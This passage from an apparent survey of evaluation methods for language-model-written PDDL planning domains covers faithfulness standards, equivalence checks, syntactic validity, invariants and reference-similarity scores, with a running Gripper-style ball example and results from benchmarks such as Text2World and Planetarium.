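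Learning methods can guarantee soundness because they start from records of actions that took place. Juba and colleagues' method first assumes that an action requires every possible condition, then removes each condition that was false in some state where the action took place. If its only record of "move" were step 4 of the seven-action plan, in which the robot walks back with an empty hand, it would keep "free" as a precondition, the same error as in Copy 3. Step 2, in which the robot walks while holding ball 1, removes that condition. On twelve competition domains, the method found the real action model from at most two such records.

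The guarantee assumes that the records come from the real system and contain every fact at every step. A language model that works from a description has no such records, so its errors can go in either direction, not only the safe one.

### Faithful to what?

A planning domain has to be faithful to something, and "the task" could mean the text of the description, what its writer intended, a reference domain that an expert has written or checked, or an environment in which the plan runs. These agree when the description is complete. For example, if the text says that the robot's one hand can hold one ball at a time, Copy 2 is wrong by all four standards.

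Without that sentence, the text might read "A robot picks up balls and carries them from room to room." Copy 2 fits this text, but an author picturing a one-handed robot would still reject it. Copy 2 would also fail a comparison with the reference domain, and its five-action plan would fail in a simulator of the one-handed robot. The model that wrote Copy 2 made a mistake only if it should have guessed that the robot had one hand.

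A less obvious gap is that the description does not say whether a move can start and end in the same room. The original domain allows such moves because nobody added a condition to exclude them. A generated domain that requires two different rooms would be over-restrictive compared with the original, though most domain authors would probably call it an improvement. Both domains are equally faithful to the description.

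The most useful standard for a domain written from a description is the described task, meaning the text plus whatever its writer would take for granted. For example, the "pick" action should delete "free" because the hand is no longer empty, and a domain without this deletion is unfaithful even if the text never mentions the hand. Where the description leaves a choice open, several domains can be faithful, as with the book-shelving descriptions that Huang and colleagues collected from business students. A reference domain represents only one of these choices.

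This standard is hard to apply mechanically. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, repeat an older observation from planning research: if the reference is informal, checking a domain against it is informal too. A person or another language model can compare the domain with the description. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested a language model as the critic on problem files. The model compared each generated file with the English description, and the researchers then inspected 24 of the outputs themselves. They judged 17 files faithful to the text and seven unfaithful. The critic rejected eight of the 17 faithful files and accepted three of the seven unfaithful ones, so it agreed with the researchers in 13 of 24 cases, little better than chance. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to use a model's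 opinion in place of a formal reference.

Comparing a file with a reference is mechanical, but it can count a legitimate choice as an error. In six domains with numbers or durations, the same researchers' automatic checks accepted 98% of the files that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote without a worked example, while only 7% matched the reference file. The checks included the unreliable critic, and a match required the same objects, facts and quantity to optimize, though names could differ. The true share of faithful files lies between these figures, but the experiment doesn't show where.

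Testing plans in a simulated environment avoids the question of how a domain file should look. The benchmark that accompanies *PDDLCoder* counts a problem as solved if every action in the plan can be applied in the environment and the final state satisfies the goal. *PDDLCoder* does not claim that the generated files are equivalent to the originals. However, the software builds each environment from a PDDL domain and problem, so the environment is a reference domain in another form. Each run also tests only the transitions along one plan, so Copy 4 would pass on the two-ball task.

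A model of a new domain may have no ground truth to be checked against. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that current evaluations use correct formal specifications and recorded runs as ground truth, and that new domains have neither.

### When two different files describe the same task

If a reference exists, the next difficulty is that a correct domain need not look like it. The ball domain could record a full hand instead of an empty one:

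```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at-robot ?r) (not (busy)))
  :effect (and (carry ?b) (not (at ?b ?r)) (busy)))
```

"Drop" would then delete "busy" instead of adding "free". The robot can do exactly what it could do before, even though the predicates differ, two of the three actions differ, and the problem file no longer needs an initial fact about the hand.

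One way to define faithfulness precisely is to compare plans. Oswald and colleagues treat two domains as equivalent if each problem Π in one domain has the same set of plans as its counterpart Π′ in the other, P_Π = P_Π′. In practice they compare a sample, but the definition has to cover all plans and all problems. On the two-ball task, for example, Copy 4 has the same shortest plans as the original, but it also has longer ones in which the robot picks up ball 1 from a room it has already left.

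Another way is to match the states of the two domains. *Computational Aspects of Plan-Dependent Model Equivalence* (Areces, Fervari and Mondejar, 2026) summarizes the standard notion, bisimulation, which pairs states of one system with states of the other. If s and s′ are a pair, and action a leads from s to t, then a must also lead from s′ to some t′ paired with t, and the same must hold in the other direction. Each state of one ball domain pairs with the state of the other that has the same facts, except that it has "busy" exactly when the first lacks "free". All sixteen reachable states have a partner, and every action leads from paired states to paired states.

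In classical planning, each action has one result, so two domains have a bisimulation between their starting states exactly when they allow the same action sequences from those states. Pairing the states that each sequence reaches in the two domains gives such a bisimulation. Bisimulation therefore covers the first condition of faithfulness. The second also requires paired states to agree on the facts that matter, such as where the balls are. Otherwise, a domain could pass even if its "drop" action recorded the ball in the wrong place, as long as it mislabeled places consistently.

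*Theory Alignment via a Classical Encoding of Regular Bisimulation* (Coulter, Ilie and colleagues) uses a planner to look for a mismatch between two domains. It merges them into one domain in which each action has the preconditions and effects of both versions, with the predicates renamed to keep the versions separate. For each action, it adds two "failure actions". One is possible only when the action is applicable in the first domain but not the second, and the other only in the reverse case. The goal is to reach a failure. If no plan exists, the two domains match for that problem. Otherwise, the plan is an example of how they differ.

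Applied to the copies, with the original as the other domain, the method would give these results:

- Copy 1 has no mismatch, so the merged problem has no plan.
- Copy 2 differs after one action. Once the robot holds ball 1, only the copy allows it to pick up ball 2.
- Copy 3 also differs after one action. With ball 1 in the hand, only the original allows the robot to move.
- Copy 4 differs after four actions: pick up ball 1, move right, drop it, move back. Only the copy then allows the robot to pick up ball 1 on the left.

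Coulter and colleagues used the method to grade 86 student groups who had written a planning domain about a hero in a dungeon. Examining the plans from the students' own files revealed errors in 11 submissions. Running the students' plans in the reference domain and the reference plans in the students' domains revealed errors in 31, and the search for mismatches found them in 67. One group's action for unlocking a door did not delete the fact that the door was locked. The hero could therefore unlock it twice, which affected none of the plans found, much like the leftover "at" fact in Copy 4. Language models also omit deletions. The method requires both domains to have the same action names, parameters and objects. It checks one problem at a time and does not compare goals.

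Shrinah and colleagues chose a looser standard, functional equivalence. Two domains are functionally equivalent if the same problems are solvable in both, even with different plans. For each domain and set of objects, they define a reach set, which contains every pair of states where some sequence of actions leads from the first to the second. The domains are equivalent if, after some one-to-one renaming of predicates, their reach sets are equal for every set of objects. For example, someone could add a "deliver" action to the ball domain that combines picking up a ball, moving and dropping it. The two-ball task would then take three actions, so the plans differ, but the robot can't reach any new state.

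Whether this standard is suitable depends on who carries out the plan. A robot with no built-in "deliver" action could not follow the three-action plan unless somebody translated it. Checking only which problems have solutions can also miss serious errors. If all goals were about which ball is in which room, Copy 2 would solve the same problems as the original, but with plans that fail. The solvable problems differ only for goals such as holding both balls, which the full definition includes.

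D-VAL checks functional equivalence from the two domain files, without a problem file, and its verdict holds for any number of objects. It took less than 43 seconds on every domain in its tests. If a domain has two actions with the same kinds of effect, such as moving a lift up and moving it down, D-VAL can sometimes prove equivalence but can never disprove it, so it may not reach a verdict. Both domains must also have the same number of predicates.

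Shrinah and colleagues also argue that two domains with the same plans for every problem must be identical apart from names. This can hold only within the restricted form of PDDL they consider, which excludes negative preconditions and effects that repeat a precondition. The "busy" domain and Copy 1 fall outside that form and are counterexamples.

### An exact test for problem files

Equivalence is easier to test when two problem files share a domain, as they do in Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Zuo and colleagues. The language model receives a correct domain file and an English description of one task, and writes only the objects, the initial state and the goal. Two problems count as equivalent if a one-to-one matching of their facts turns the states, initial state, goal states and actions of one into those of the other. Because the domain is the same, finding a matching only requires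 pairing up the objects.

The main complication is the goal, because different lists of goal facts can describe the same final states. In the two-ball problem, also requiring the robot's hand to be free does not change the goal's meaning, because a one-handed robot holds nothing when both balls are on the floor. Requiring the robot to be on the right would change the meaning, because it excludes the final state in which the robot has walked back to the left.

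The test therefore has three steps:

1. It turns the initial state and the goal of each file into graphs, in which objects and facts are nodes and an edge links each fact to the objects it mentions.
2. It adds to each goal every fact that is true in all reachable states satisfying it, such as "free" in the example.
3. It joins the initial and goal graphs of each file and checks whether the two results have the same structure.

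Zuo and colleagues prove that the test returns "true" if and only if the problems are equivalent under their definition. The second step needs a separate program for each domain, and they wrote programs for block stacking, Gripper and a slightly simplified domain about painting floor tiles.

Some descriptions don't specify which objects to use, such as one that asks for a tower of three blocks without naming them. For these descriptions, the test checks the initial states and the goals separately, so any choice of blocks passes. Even the stricter form of the test ignores names. If both balls start on the left and the description asks for ball 1 on the right, a file whose goal puts ball 2 there also passes, because swapping the two names turns it into the correct file. Ignoring names is reasonable for a puzzle, but less so for a robot that has to fetch a particular parcel.

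Of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote in 2024, 96.1% parsed, 94.4% were solvable and 24.8% were correct. Almost 70% were therefore solvable but described a different problem from the reference. Part of this gap came from notation. The models often declared object types in domains that have none, apparently because they had seen typed versions in training, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. The best model, the open Gemma 2 27B, got 34.2% correct after additional training on the benchmark's own examples.

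Some newer models pass this test on nearly all problems. Rosa and colleagues ran the same equivalence check on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair that did not use the reference. GPT-5.5 produced equivalent files for 93% of the problems without a worked example and 98% with one, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did so for all of them in both conditions. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached only 27% and 42%. Without a worked example, 77% of Opus 4.7's files matched the reference fact by fact after renaming, so the other 23% were correct but written differently. The test assumes a correct domain file, and all of these models had one in the prompt.

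## Syntactic validity

A planner can use a domain only if it can read the file. A file is syntactically valid if it follows PDDL's grammar and uses names, types and argument counts consistently. Most evaluations of generated domains begin with this check because a program can do it without a reference domain and get the same result every time.

### What a parser and type checker test

Five broken versions of "pick" show the kinds of error such a program finds. Each differs from the original in one line:

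```
Bracket   :effect (and (carry ?b) (not (at ?b ?r) (not (free)))
Keyword   :preconditions (and (at ?b ?r) (at-robot ?r) (free))
Name      :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at-robot ?r) (hand-empty))
Type      :precondition (and (at ?r ?b) (at-robot ?r) (free))
Count     :effect (and (carry ?b ?r) (not (at ?b ?r)) (not (free)))
```

The bracket and keyword errors break the grammar. Without the bracket after (at ?b ?r), the two deletions run together, but "not" can contain only one condition. The keyword should be the singular ":precondition". *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* reports that open models made this mistake repeatedly. In tests by Oswald and colleagues on seven models from 2023, unmatched brackets invalidated less than 1% of the actions from any model, while misplaced words and symbols invalidated up to 27%.

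The third line uses the predicate "hand-empty", but the domain declares only "free". A reader understands that they mean the same thing, but the planner can't match them. The same check covers variables missing from an action's parameters, undeclared types and undeclared language features. For example, if an author adds (not (= ?from ?to)) to "move" so that the robot can't move to the room it is already in, the :requirements line must list :equality and :negative-preconditions.

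The last two lines misuse declared names. The expression (at ?r ?b) puts a room inside a ball, and "carry" takes one argument, not two. Wrong argument counts affected between 4% and 22% of the actions in the tests by Oswald and colleagues.

A type checker can only catch mix-ups between objects of different types. Helmert's original Gripper domain has no types, so (at ?r ?b) would pass the check, and the robot could never pick anything up. In "move", both parameters are rooms, so a version that swaps ?from and ?to also passes. Liu, Kong and colleagues' rule-based validator can't detect this kind of swap, so they have a language model review each action for it.

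Oswald and colleagues record only the first error found, so an action with a missing bracket and a wrong type counts only as a bracket error. Their counts therefore understate how often models get types and arguments wrong.

### Executable files and executable plans

*Text2World* calls the share of files that parse and pass a validator "executability", and *Agent2World* (2025) uses the word the same way. In VAL, the word describes plans whose steps can all be taken. *LAPI(S)2* (Musumeci, Drid and colleagues) uses it for plans that run in a simulator of the true domain. All the plans from its system passed VAL in the generated domains, but only 73% ran in the simulator.

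*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "executable" in a third sense. Its "executable subset" contains the problems, about 460,000 out of 1.7 million, for which Fast Downward found a plan within a fixed budget. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues use "executable" both for domains that pass a parser and for problem files that yield plans.

All four altered copies of the ball domain are executable by *Text2World*'s definition, although Copy 3 yields no plan and the five-action plan from Copy 2 fails when the robot follows it.

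### Twenty models without examples or training

In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) tested twenty models from seven providers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The prompts contained no worked examples. In one task, the models wrote single actions from 160 descriptions and a list of predicates. In another, they received a correct domain file and wrote problem files for 13,203 descriptions from Planetarium.

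For both tasks, the results show how many outputs were "parsable", "solvable" and "equivalent" to the reference. For actions, "solvable" means that the action fits the rest of the domain, with the right types and argument counts, and no planner is involved. The parsable and solvable shares were within a few points of each other for every model, so a model that got the grammar right usually got the types right too. The equivalent shares were notably lower.

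The Llama models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, did very badly on actions because they wrote ":preconditions" instead of ":precondition". Some other models wrote "(action" instead of "(:action". Yet on problem files, which don't contain the precondition keyword, the largest Llama model had the highest share of equivalent files of all twenty models, about 32%. GPT-4o-mini had the most parsable problem files but one of the lowest shares of equivalent ones.

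A validity score of zero can therefore result from a small, uniform mistake. In *Text2World*, the two Llama 3.1 models tested also produced no valid domains, even after three rounds of error messages. After additional training on 601 generated domains, about half of their first drafts were valid. Their errors in preconditions and effects were harder to remove. The smaller model's F1 score for preconditions, which measures overlap with the reference from 0 to 100, reached only 32.

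### Three ways of drafting compared

In a workshop paper at the 2026 planning conference ICAPS, Tantakoun and colleagues tested how the drafting method affects validity. They used about 100 domains from *Text2World* and nine models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Every prompt included a description of the domain, its predicates, a short description of the actions and two worked examples. The models wrote the whole domain in one pass, one action at a time, or in the smaller steps of GRAN2PLAN. If the file failed the check, the model received it back with an error message, up to three times.

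The table gives averages over the nine models, before and after correction. The precondition score is the F1 score.

| Drafting method | Valid files | Precondition score, all files | Precondition score, valid files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain in one pass | 32.4% → 87.0% | 23.1 → 57.1 | 71 → 66 |
| One action at a time | 64.9% → 93.3% | 48.4 → 64.1 | 75 → 69 |
| GRAN2PLAN | 61.1% → 92.7% | 46.2 → 63.6 | 76 → 69 |

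The published averages count an invalid file as zero, so much of the rise in the precondition score comes from files that became valid. The last column removes this effect by dividing each score by the share of valid files, and there the scores fall. By the same arithmetic, files that were valid from the start scored between 71 and 76 on average, and files that became valid through correction scored between 55 and 62.

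Some of this difference may come from harder domains, in which models make more errors of every kind. But the correction prompt contained only the faulty file and the error message, not the task description. Tantakoun and colleagues say this led to narrow fixes that moved the domain away from its intended meaning. The "pick" action that requires "hand-empty" shows how this can happen. Replacing the undeclared predicate with "free" repairs the action, but deleting the condition also removes the error message and produces Copy 2.

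A further experiment with GPT-4.1 supports this explanation. Checking each action as soon as the model wrote it raised the share of valid domains at the first full check from 63% to 84%. After the final corrections, however, the version with these checks had slightly fewer valid domains (91% against 94%) and a lower precondition score (59.6 against 64.5). Its actions were often incomplete or oversimplified. In another test, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the writer, a second model reviewed each action for missing or unnecessary conditions. The share of valid files stayed the same or rose slightly, but the precondition score fell from 65.9 to between 55.2 and 63.7, depending on the reviewer. The reviewers often suggested removing predicates that the action needed.

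### Which errors occur, and what error messages do

Tantakoun and colleagues sort the errors into three classes:

- Syntax errors include unexpected symbols, missing code and features missing from the :requirements line.
- Declaration errors include undeclared names and the use of one name for two things.
- Semantic errors include wrong types, wrong argument counts and circular type hierarchies, in which two types are each a subtype of the other.

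"Semantic" here refers to errors that a checker can find from the file alone. In other papers, the word covers missing preconditions and wrong effects, which such a checker cannot detect.

Of the 606 errors in the first drafts written in one pass, 531 were syntax errors. There were almost exactly as many invalid files as errors, so the count seems to include only the first error in each file. Many of the syntax errors were missing entries in the :requirements line. With the other two methods, a program works out this line from the rest of the file, so the model can't get it wrong. This explains part of the gap between the one-pass method's low starting score and the other methods' scores, but it is unclear how much. The gap was largest for some of the smaller or faster models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% of domains were valid when written in one pass and 76% when written one action at a time.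 For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 24% and 67%.

Models also added types to domains that had none, which caused name conflicts. In Helmert's Gripper, for example, "room" and "ball" are predicates, so types with the same names conflict with them. The models often renamed the types instead of deleting them. Syntax and declaration errors mostly disappeared with correction, but circular hierarchies and mismatched types often remained.

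The content of the error messages made a difference. The original *Text2World* experiments used a checker called Tarski. For the "pick" action with (at ?r ?b), its message would show only that ?r is a room where a ball belongs. Tantakoun and colleagues switched to a library called pddl, whose messages also include the predicate, the argument and the action, and they numbered the lines of the file. After three corrections, 91% of o3-mini's one-pass domains were valid, up from 84.2% in the original experiments, and DeepSeek-R1's share rose from 89.1% to 93%. Both models had started lower than in the original experiments, o3-mini at 34% instead of 54.5%. But the prompts had also changed, so the better messages may not account for the whole improvement.

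The checkers also differ in strictness. The pddl library accepted undeclared variables, mismatched types and wrong argument counts, so Tantakoun and colleagues had to add their own checks. Without these, the versions of "pick" with (at ?r ?b) and (carry ?b ?r) would have counted as valid. Percentages of valid files are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies used equally strict checkers.

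Tantakoun and colleagues also tried a higher limit on corrections and found that repeated correction made the domains worse. They recommend writing one action at a time and checking the finished file. With Claude Sonnet 4, this cost $22 for all the domains, compared with $8 for one pass and $40 for GRAN2PLAN.

*Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) describes a system that revises its PDDL files while it explores a simulated household. The system usually fixed missing type declarations and mismatched parameter names after a clear error message from the planner. Even so, about a third of 27 errors sampled from failed runs involved syntax or types.

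### Consistency between actions

A syntactically valid file can contain actions that don't fit together, as when "pick" makes carry(b) true but "drop" requires holding(b). A type checker accepts the file if it declares both predicates. A program can still find the mistake without a reference domain by comparing the actions' effects and preconditions.

Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, built such comparisons into the generation process. GPT-4 wrote a domain and a problem together in JSON, and a program converted them to PDDL, which avoided mistakes in PDDL's punctuation. Before the conversion, a set of checks sent each error back to GPT-4 with a suggested fix. Most of the errors were ordinary ones, such as wrong types (37%) and parameters missing from the action's declaration (26%). Two further checks looked for facts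 in the initial state that no action requires and goal facts that no action produces. Together these made up less than 2% of the errors.

Smirnov and colleagues then ran Fast Downward. If it found no plan, their program searched for preconditions that no action makes true and that the initial state lacks. In the example above, this search would identify holding(b). If Fast Downward found a plan, the program listed any actions the plan did not use. If the plan used every action, they considered the domain valid for that problem.

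In five runs on Gripper, the first drafts had 7 to 18 errors, GPT-4 removed them in two or three rounds, and the planner found a plan every time. The first drafts of the tyre-changing domain had 92 to 162 errors, and in four of five runs the goal was unreachable at the end. Smirnov and colleagues did not assess whether the domains described their tasks correctly and expected a person to do the final check. Before planning, Musumeci and colleagues check for similar faults, such as actions that can never become possible.

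All four copies of the ball domain pass the comparisons between actions, because each precondition is either true at the start or an effect of some action. Fast Downward would report that Copy 3 has no plan. The other three would count as valid, because their shortest plans use "pick", "move" and "drop".

### Invariants

An invariant is a property that holds in every state the actions can reach. In the ball domain, each ball is always in the left room, the right room or the robot's hand, so exactly one of at(b, left), at(b, right) and carry(b) is true for each ball b.

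We can prove this by counting how many of the three facts are true for each ball. The count starts at one. "Pick" deletes an "at" fact and adds "carry", "drop" does the reverse, and "move" changes neither, so the count stays at one. In Copy 4, "pick" adds "carry" without deleting the "at" fact, so the count rises to two after the first action. Copy 4 violates the invariant even though its shortest plans are correct. The other three copies satisfy it.

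Programs can find such properties themselves. Fast Downward searches for groups of facts of which at most one can be true, to make planning more efficient. In one domain from *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026), it found that an object can't be on two tables at once, or on a table and in the gripper, and that the gripper can't hold two objects at once, or be empty while holding one. The search depends on the initial state as well as the actions. If a problem file leaves out the facts about an object, Fast Downward may drop the object and the invariants that mention it.

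The property of the gripper corresponds to a second invariant of the ball domain, that exactly one of free, carry(ball1) and carry(ball2) is true. Copy 2 violates this when the robot picks up the second ball. A program that searches Copy 2 for invariants will not find this one, but only someone who expected it would see its absence as a sign of an error. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) describes such a case in a competition domain about planetary rovers. A rover's store should always be either full or empty, but the program did not find that invariant because the domain modelled one action, also called "drop", incorrectly.

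Invariant checks therefore work without a reference domain, but somebody has to know which invariants the task should have. Casciani, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *A Requirements Engineering-Driven Methodology for Planning Domain Generation via LLMs*, use a program to extract the invariants from a generated domain and a language model to correct the domain based on them. They assume that a humanoid robot with limited hand capacity will carry out the plans, which is the kind of knowledge needed to reject Copy 2. They report that experts and a language model judged the resulting domains, for a synthetic set of room environments, to be syntactically correct and semantically sound. The language model's judgment is weak evidence, because in a test for *Text2World* a language model's error ratings barely agreed with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is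 perfect agreement).

An over-restrictive domain can't violate the true domain's invariants. If every action it allows is also possible in the true domain and has the same result, it reaches only states that the true domain also reaches, where the invariants hold. Copy 3 satisfies both the invariant about the balls and the one about the hand. It also has an invariant that the original lacks, which is that no ball is ever in the right-hand room. A person reading a list of the copy's invariants could spot the fault from this one, but a program that tests only the expected invariants would miss it.

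## Similarity to a reference domain

Comparing Copy 3 with a reference domain reveals the fault that checking a list of expected invariants misses, because a program can find every precondition and effect that occurs in only one of the two files. Researchers turn these differences into several scores, all of which measure how far two files differ but not how much the differences matter.

### Counting the differences

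Planning researchers call a single condition in a precondition or effect, such as (free) or (not (free)), a literal. The ball domain has 14 literals, six in preconditions and eight in effects. Oswald and colleagues define the action reconstruction error (ARE) between two versions a and a′ of an action as

ARE(a, a′) = |pre(a) △ pre(a′)| + |add(a) △ add(a′)| + |del(a) △ del(a′)|

where △ collects the items that are in one set but not in both, and the bars count them. The idea is older than language models. *TempAMLSI* (2021), which learns planning domains from action sequences, notes that most work on learning domains used a "syntactical error". Vyas and colleagues scale the difference and subtract it from one, so that identical actions score 1.

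A count of errors does not show whether the generated file has too much or too little in it. For this reason *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019) uses precision and recall, calculated separately for preconditions, add effects and delete effects. Precision is the share of generated literals that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of reference literals that are also in the generated domain. The F1 score combines them:

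F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each altered copy of the ball domain differs from the original in one literal, so each has an ARE of 1. In Copy 2, "pick" has two of the three correct preconditions and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1, its recall 2/3 and its F1 0.8. In Copy 3, "move" has the one correct precondition and an extra one, so its precision is 1/2, its recall 1 and its F1 0.67. The effects of "pick" have an F1 of 0.8 in Copy 4 and 0.86 in Copy 1. Copy 1 is harmless and the other three are wrong, but all four have the same ARE, and Copy 1's F1 is only slightly higher than those of Copies 2 and 4.

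Averaging hides the faults further. The mean precondition F1 over all three actions is 0.93 for Copy 2 and 0.89 for Copy 3. Pooling the preconditions of all actions before calculating F1 gives 0.91 for Copy 2 and 0.92 for Copy 3, so the averaging method determines which copy scores higher.

### Why the count misses what matters

A precondition matters only if some reachable state satisfies all the action's other preconditions but not this one. An effect matters only if it changes some reachable state in which the action is possible. Whether either matters depends on the other actions and on the objects in the problem, but ARE and F1 compare each action only with its counterpart in the reference domain.

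The same missing literal can therefore be harmless in one problem and serious in another. If the problem contains only one ball, Copy 2 behaves exactly like the original, because a robot holding that ball has nothing left to pick up, so the precondition (free) never makes a difference. If there is a second ball, Copy 2 lets the robot pick it up while still holding the first.

For preconditions, recall corresponds to soundness and precision to completeness, if soundness means, as it does for Aineto and Scala, that every transition in the model is also possible in reality. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* suggests the opposite pairing, with precision as a notion of soundness and recall as a notion of completeness. Copy 2 has perfect precondition precision but is not sound, because its missing condition allows transitions that are impossible in reality. Copy 3 has perfect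 recall but is not complete.

Research on learning safe action models avoids this problem by comparing states instead of literals. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) warns that textual differences may not show how useful a domain is for solving problems. It measures "semantic" precision and recall, which for an action's preconditions amount to

precision = |app′ ∩ app| / |app′|
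recall = |app′ ∩ app| / |app|

where app′ is the set of test states in which the action is applicable in the learned domain, and app is the corresponding set for the real one. In the sixteen reachable states of the two-ball problem, the original allows "pick" in eight combinations of state, ball and room. Copy 2 allows these eight and four more, so its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1. Copy 3 allows "move" in half the states in which the original does, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. These are the literal scores with precision and recall exchanged.

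*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) reports both literal and semantic scores, because an extra precondition lowers literal precision even if it never prevents the action. For example, if "pick" also required that the robot not already be carrying the ball, its literal precision would fall to 3/4, but its semantic precision and recall would stay at 1.

### When the names differ

Literal comparison assumes that both files use the same predicates. Suppose a model writes the ball domain correctly but calls the fourth predicate "hand-empty" instead of "free". The two domains behave identically, but the ARE is 6, because three of the original literals are missing and three others have been added.

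The learning methods had this difficulty too. In *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning*, a learner given only the states before and after a sequence of actions could learn "stack" with the preconditions and effects of "unstack", and vice versa. The learned domain fitted the examples but scored poorly against the reference. Oswald and colleagues avoid the naming problem by listing the reference domain's predicates in the prompt.

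Liu, Kong and colleagues let the model choose its own predicates and then match them to the reference's by meaning. Their score, semantic coverage, is the share of reference literals that have an equivalent in the same action of the generated domain. Two literals are equivalent if they are of the same type (precondition, add effect or delete effect), take compatible arguments in the same roles and mean the same thing. A language model proposes the matches, and two of the researchers check them. The version with "hand-empty" would score 100%. The version with "busy" would still fail to match on two of its eight effects, because its "pick" adds "busy" where the reference deletes "free".

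Semantic coverage measures only recall, so extra literals don't lower the score. Copy 3 would score 100% for both preconditions and effects, even though the two-ball task can't be solved with it. The domains that Liu, Kong and colleagues generated covered 97% to 99% of the reference literals on average. On Grippers, GPT-5-mini's domain covered 88% of the effects, about the same as missing one effect in eight, and the planner still solved every test problem. On Barman, its coverage was above 90%, but the planner solved only a third of the problems.

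Another method compares the files as plain text using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The similarity is one minus this distance divided by the length of the longer text, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The ball domain is about 740 characters long, and Copy 2 lacks seven of them, so they are 99% similar. The "hand-empty" version is only 95% similar to the original. Changing the line breaks would also lower the score.

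| Domain | ARE | F1 of each altered part | Text similarity | Semantic coverage (preconditions, effects) | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 98% | 100%, 100% | yes |
| Copy 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 99% | 83%, 100% | no |
| Copy 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 98% | 100%, 100% | no |
| Copy 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 95% | 100%, 88% | no |
| "hand-empty" for "free" | 6 | 0.67 | 95% | 100%, 100% | yes |

### How Text2World was built

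The best-known benchmark that uses these scores is *Text2World* (Hu, Chen et al., Findings of ACL 2025). Earlier studies had mostly used fewer than 20 domains. Some had judged a domain by whether it led to successful plans, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong when planning fails.

Hu and colleagues collected 1,801 PDDL files from public repositories and planning competitions. They removed files that did not parse, near-duplicates, files of more than 5,000 tokens, and domains with more than 40 predicates or 20 actions. They also removed unsuitable domains by hand, such as a version of block stacking with deliberately misleading names. This left 264 domains. Six computer science graduates wrote descriptions of these domains, and two senior experts checked each one. The final set has 103 domains, two used as worked examples and 101 as tests.

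Each description has a general paragraph, a list of predicates with explanations, and a list of actions with their parameters and a short sentence about each. These sentences leave out preconditions and effects. For example, the Gripper description states that the robot can pick up a ball in a room using its gripper, but the model must infer that the gripper has to be free beforehand and is no longer free afterwards.

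Because the files came from public sources, models might have memorized them. To test this, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of each domain and had it write the rest. They then looked for ten-token stretches that matched the original with at most four mismatches, ignoring PDDL keywords and variables. The contamination rate was 0.04, compared with 0.47 for domains from earlier studies. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could not reproduce the files nearly word for word. However, a model could still have learned a domain well enough to write it in other words, and the test did not cover the other models.

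A generated file gets a text similarity score whether or not it parses. The F1 scores for predicates, parameters, preconditions and effects are computed only for files that parse, and the published averages count all others as zero. Hu and colleagues' metrics, which they call "execution-based", do not involve running a planner or executing actions.

### Results by model

Hu and colleagues tested 16 models from nine families. They gave the models no worked examples and instructed them to reason step by step. The models then had up to three attempts to correct syntax errors in their files. The table gives results for eight of the models. The last column again divides each precondition score by the share of valid files.

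| Model | Valid files, before → after correction | Text similarity, before correction | Precondition F1, all files | Precondition F1, valid files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% → 89.1% | 84.3 | 57.6 → 65.0 | 80 → 73 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% → 75.2% | 84.5 | 49.3 → 56.4 | 82 → 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.4% → 79.2% | 84.7 | 45.1 → 58.6 | 80 → 74 |
| o3-mini | 54.5% → 84.2% | 83.0 | 36.8 → 50.4 | 68 → 60 |
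| o1-mini | 49.5% → 69.3% | 82.5 | 28.9 → 38.0 | 58 → 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% → 72.3% | 82.6 | 34.9 → 47.5 | 72 → 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% → 64.4% | 73.2 | 37.4 → 44.0 | 82 → 68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% → 0% | 83.6 | 0 → 0 | |

Text similarity is close to useless here. Llama 3.1 70B did not write one valid file, yet its score is higher than o3-mini's.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning are better at writing world models. The table supports this for DeepSeek-R1 mainly because more of its files parsed. Among valid files, its first drafts scored no higher than GPT-4o's, and the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini scored lower. This comparison is rough, because a model with few valid files may have produced them only for easier domains.

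The predicate score adds little to the validity check, because the prompt lists the predicates and any model that copies the list gets them right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.7 for predicates, and 72.3% of its files were valid.

These scores can be much higher than the share of domains that are correct. Hu and colleagues checked by hand the domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with two worked examples in the prompt. After correction, 88% of the files were valid, and the F1 score was 71 for preconditions and 73 for effects, but only 24 of the 101 domains were correct. Of the rest, 12 had syntax errors and 65 had semantic errors, most often because something was missing. Nine of the 91 problems counted as semantic errors were differences in form that did not change the meaning, so as many as 33 domains may be correct.

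The gap is less surprising given how errors add up. If each literal independently has a 95% chance of being right, a domain with 14 literals has about a 50% chance of being entirely right. For a domain with 109 literals, such as Barman, the chance is below 1%.

### The remedies Hu and colleagues tried

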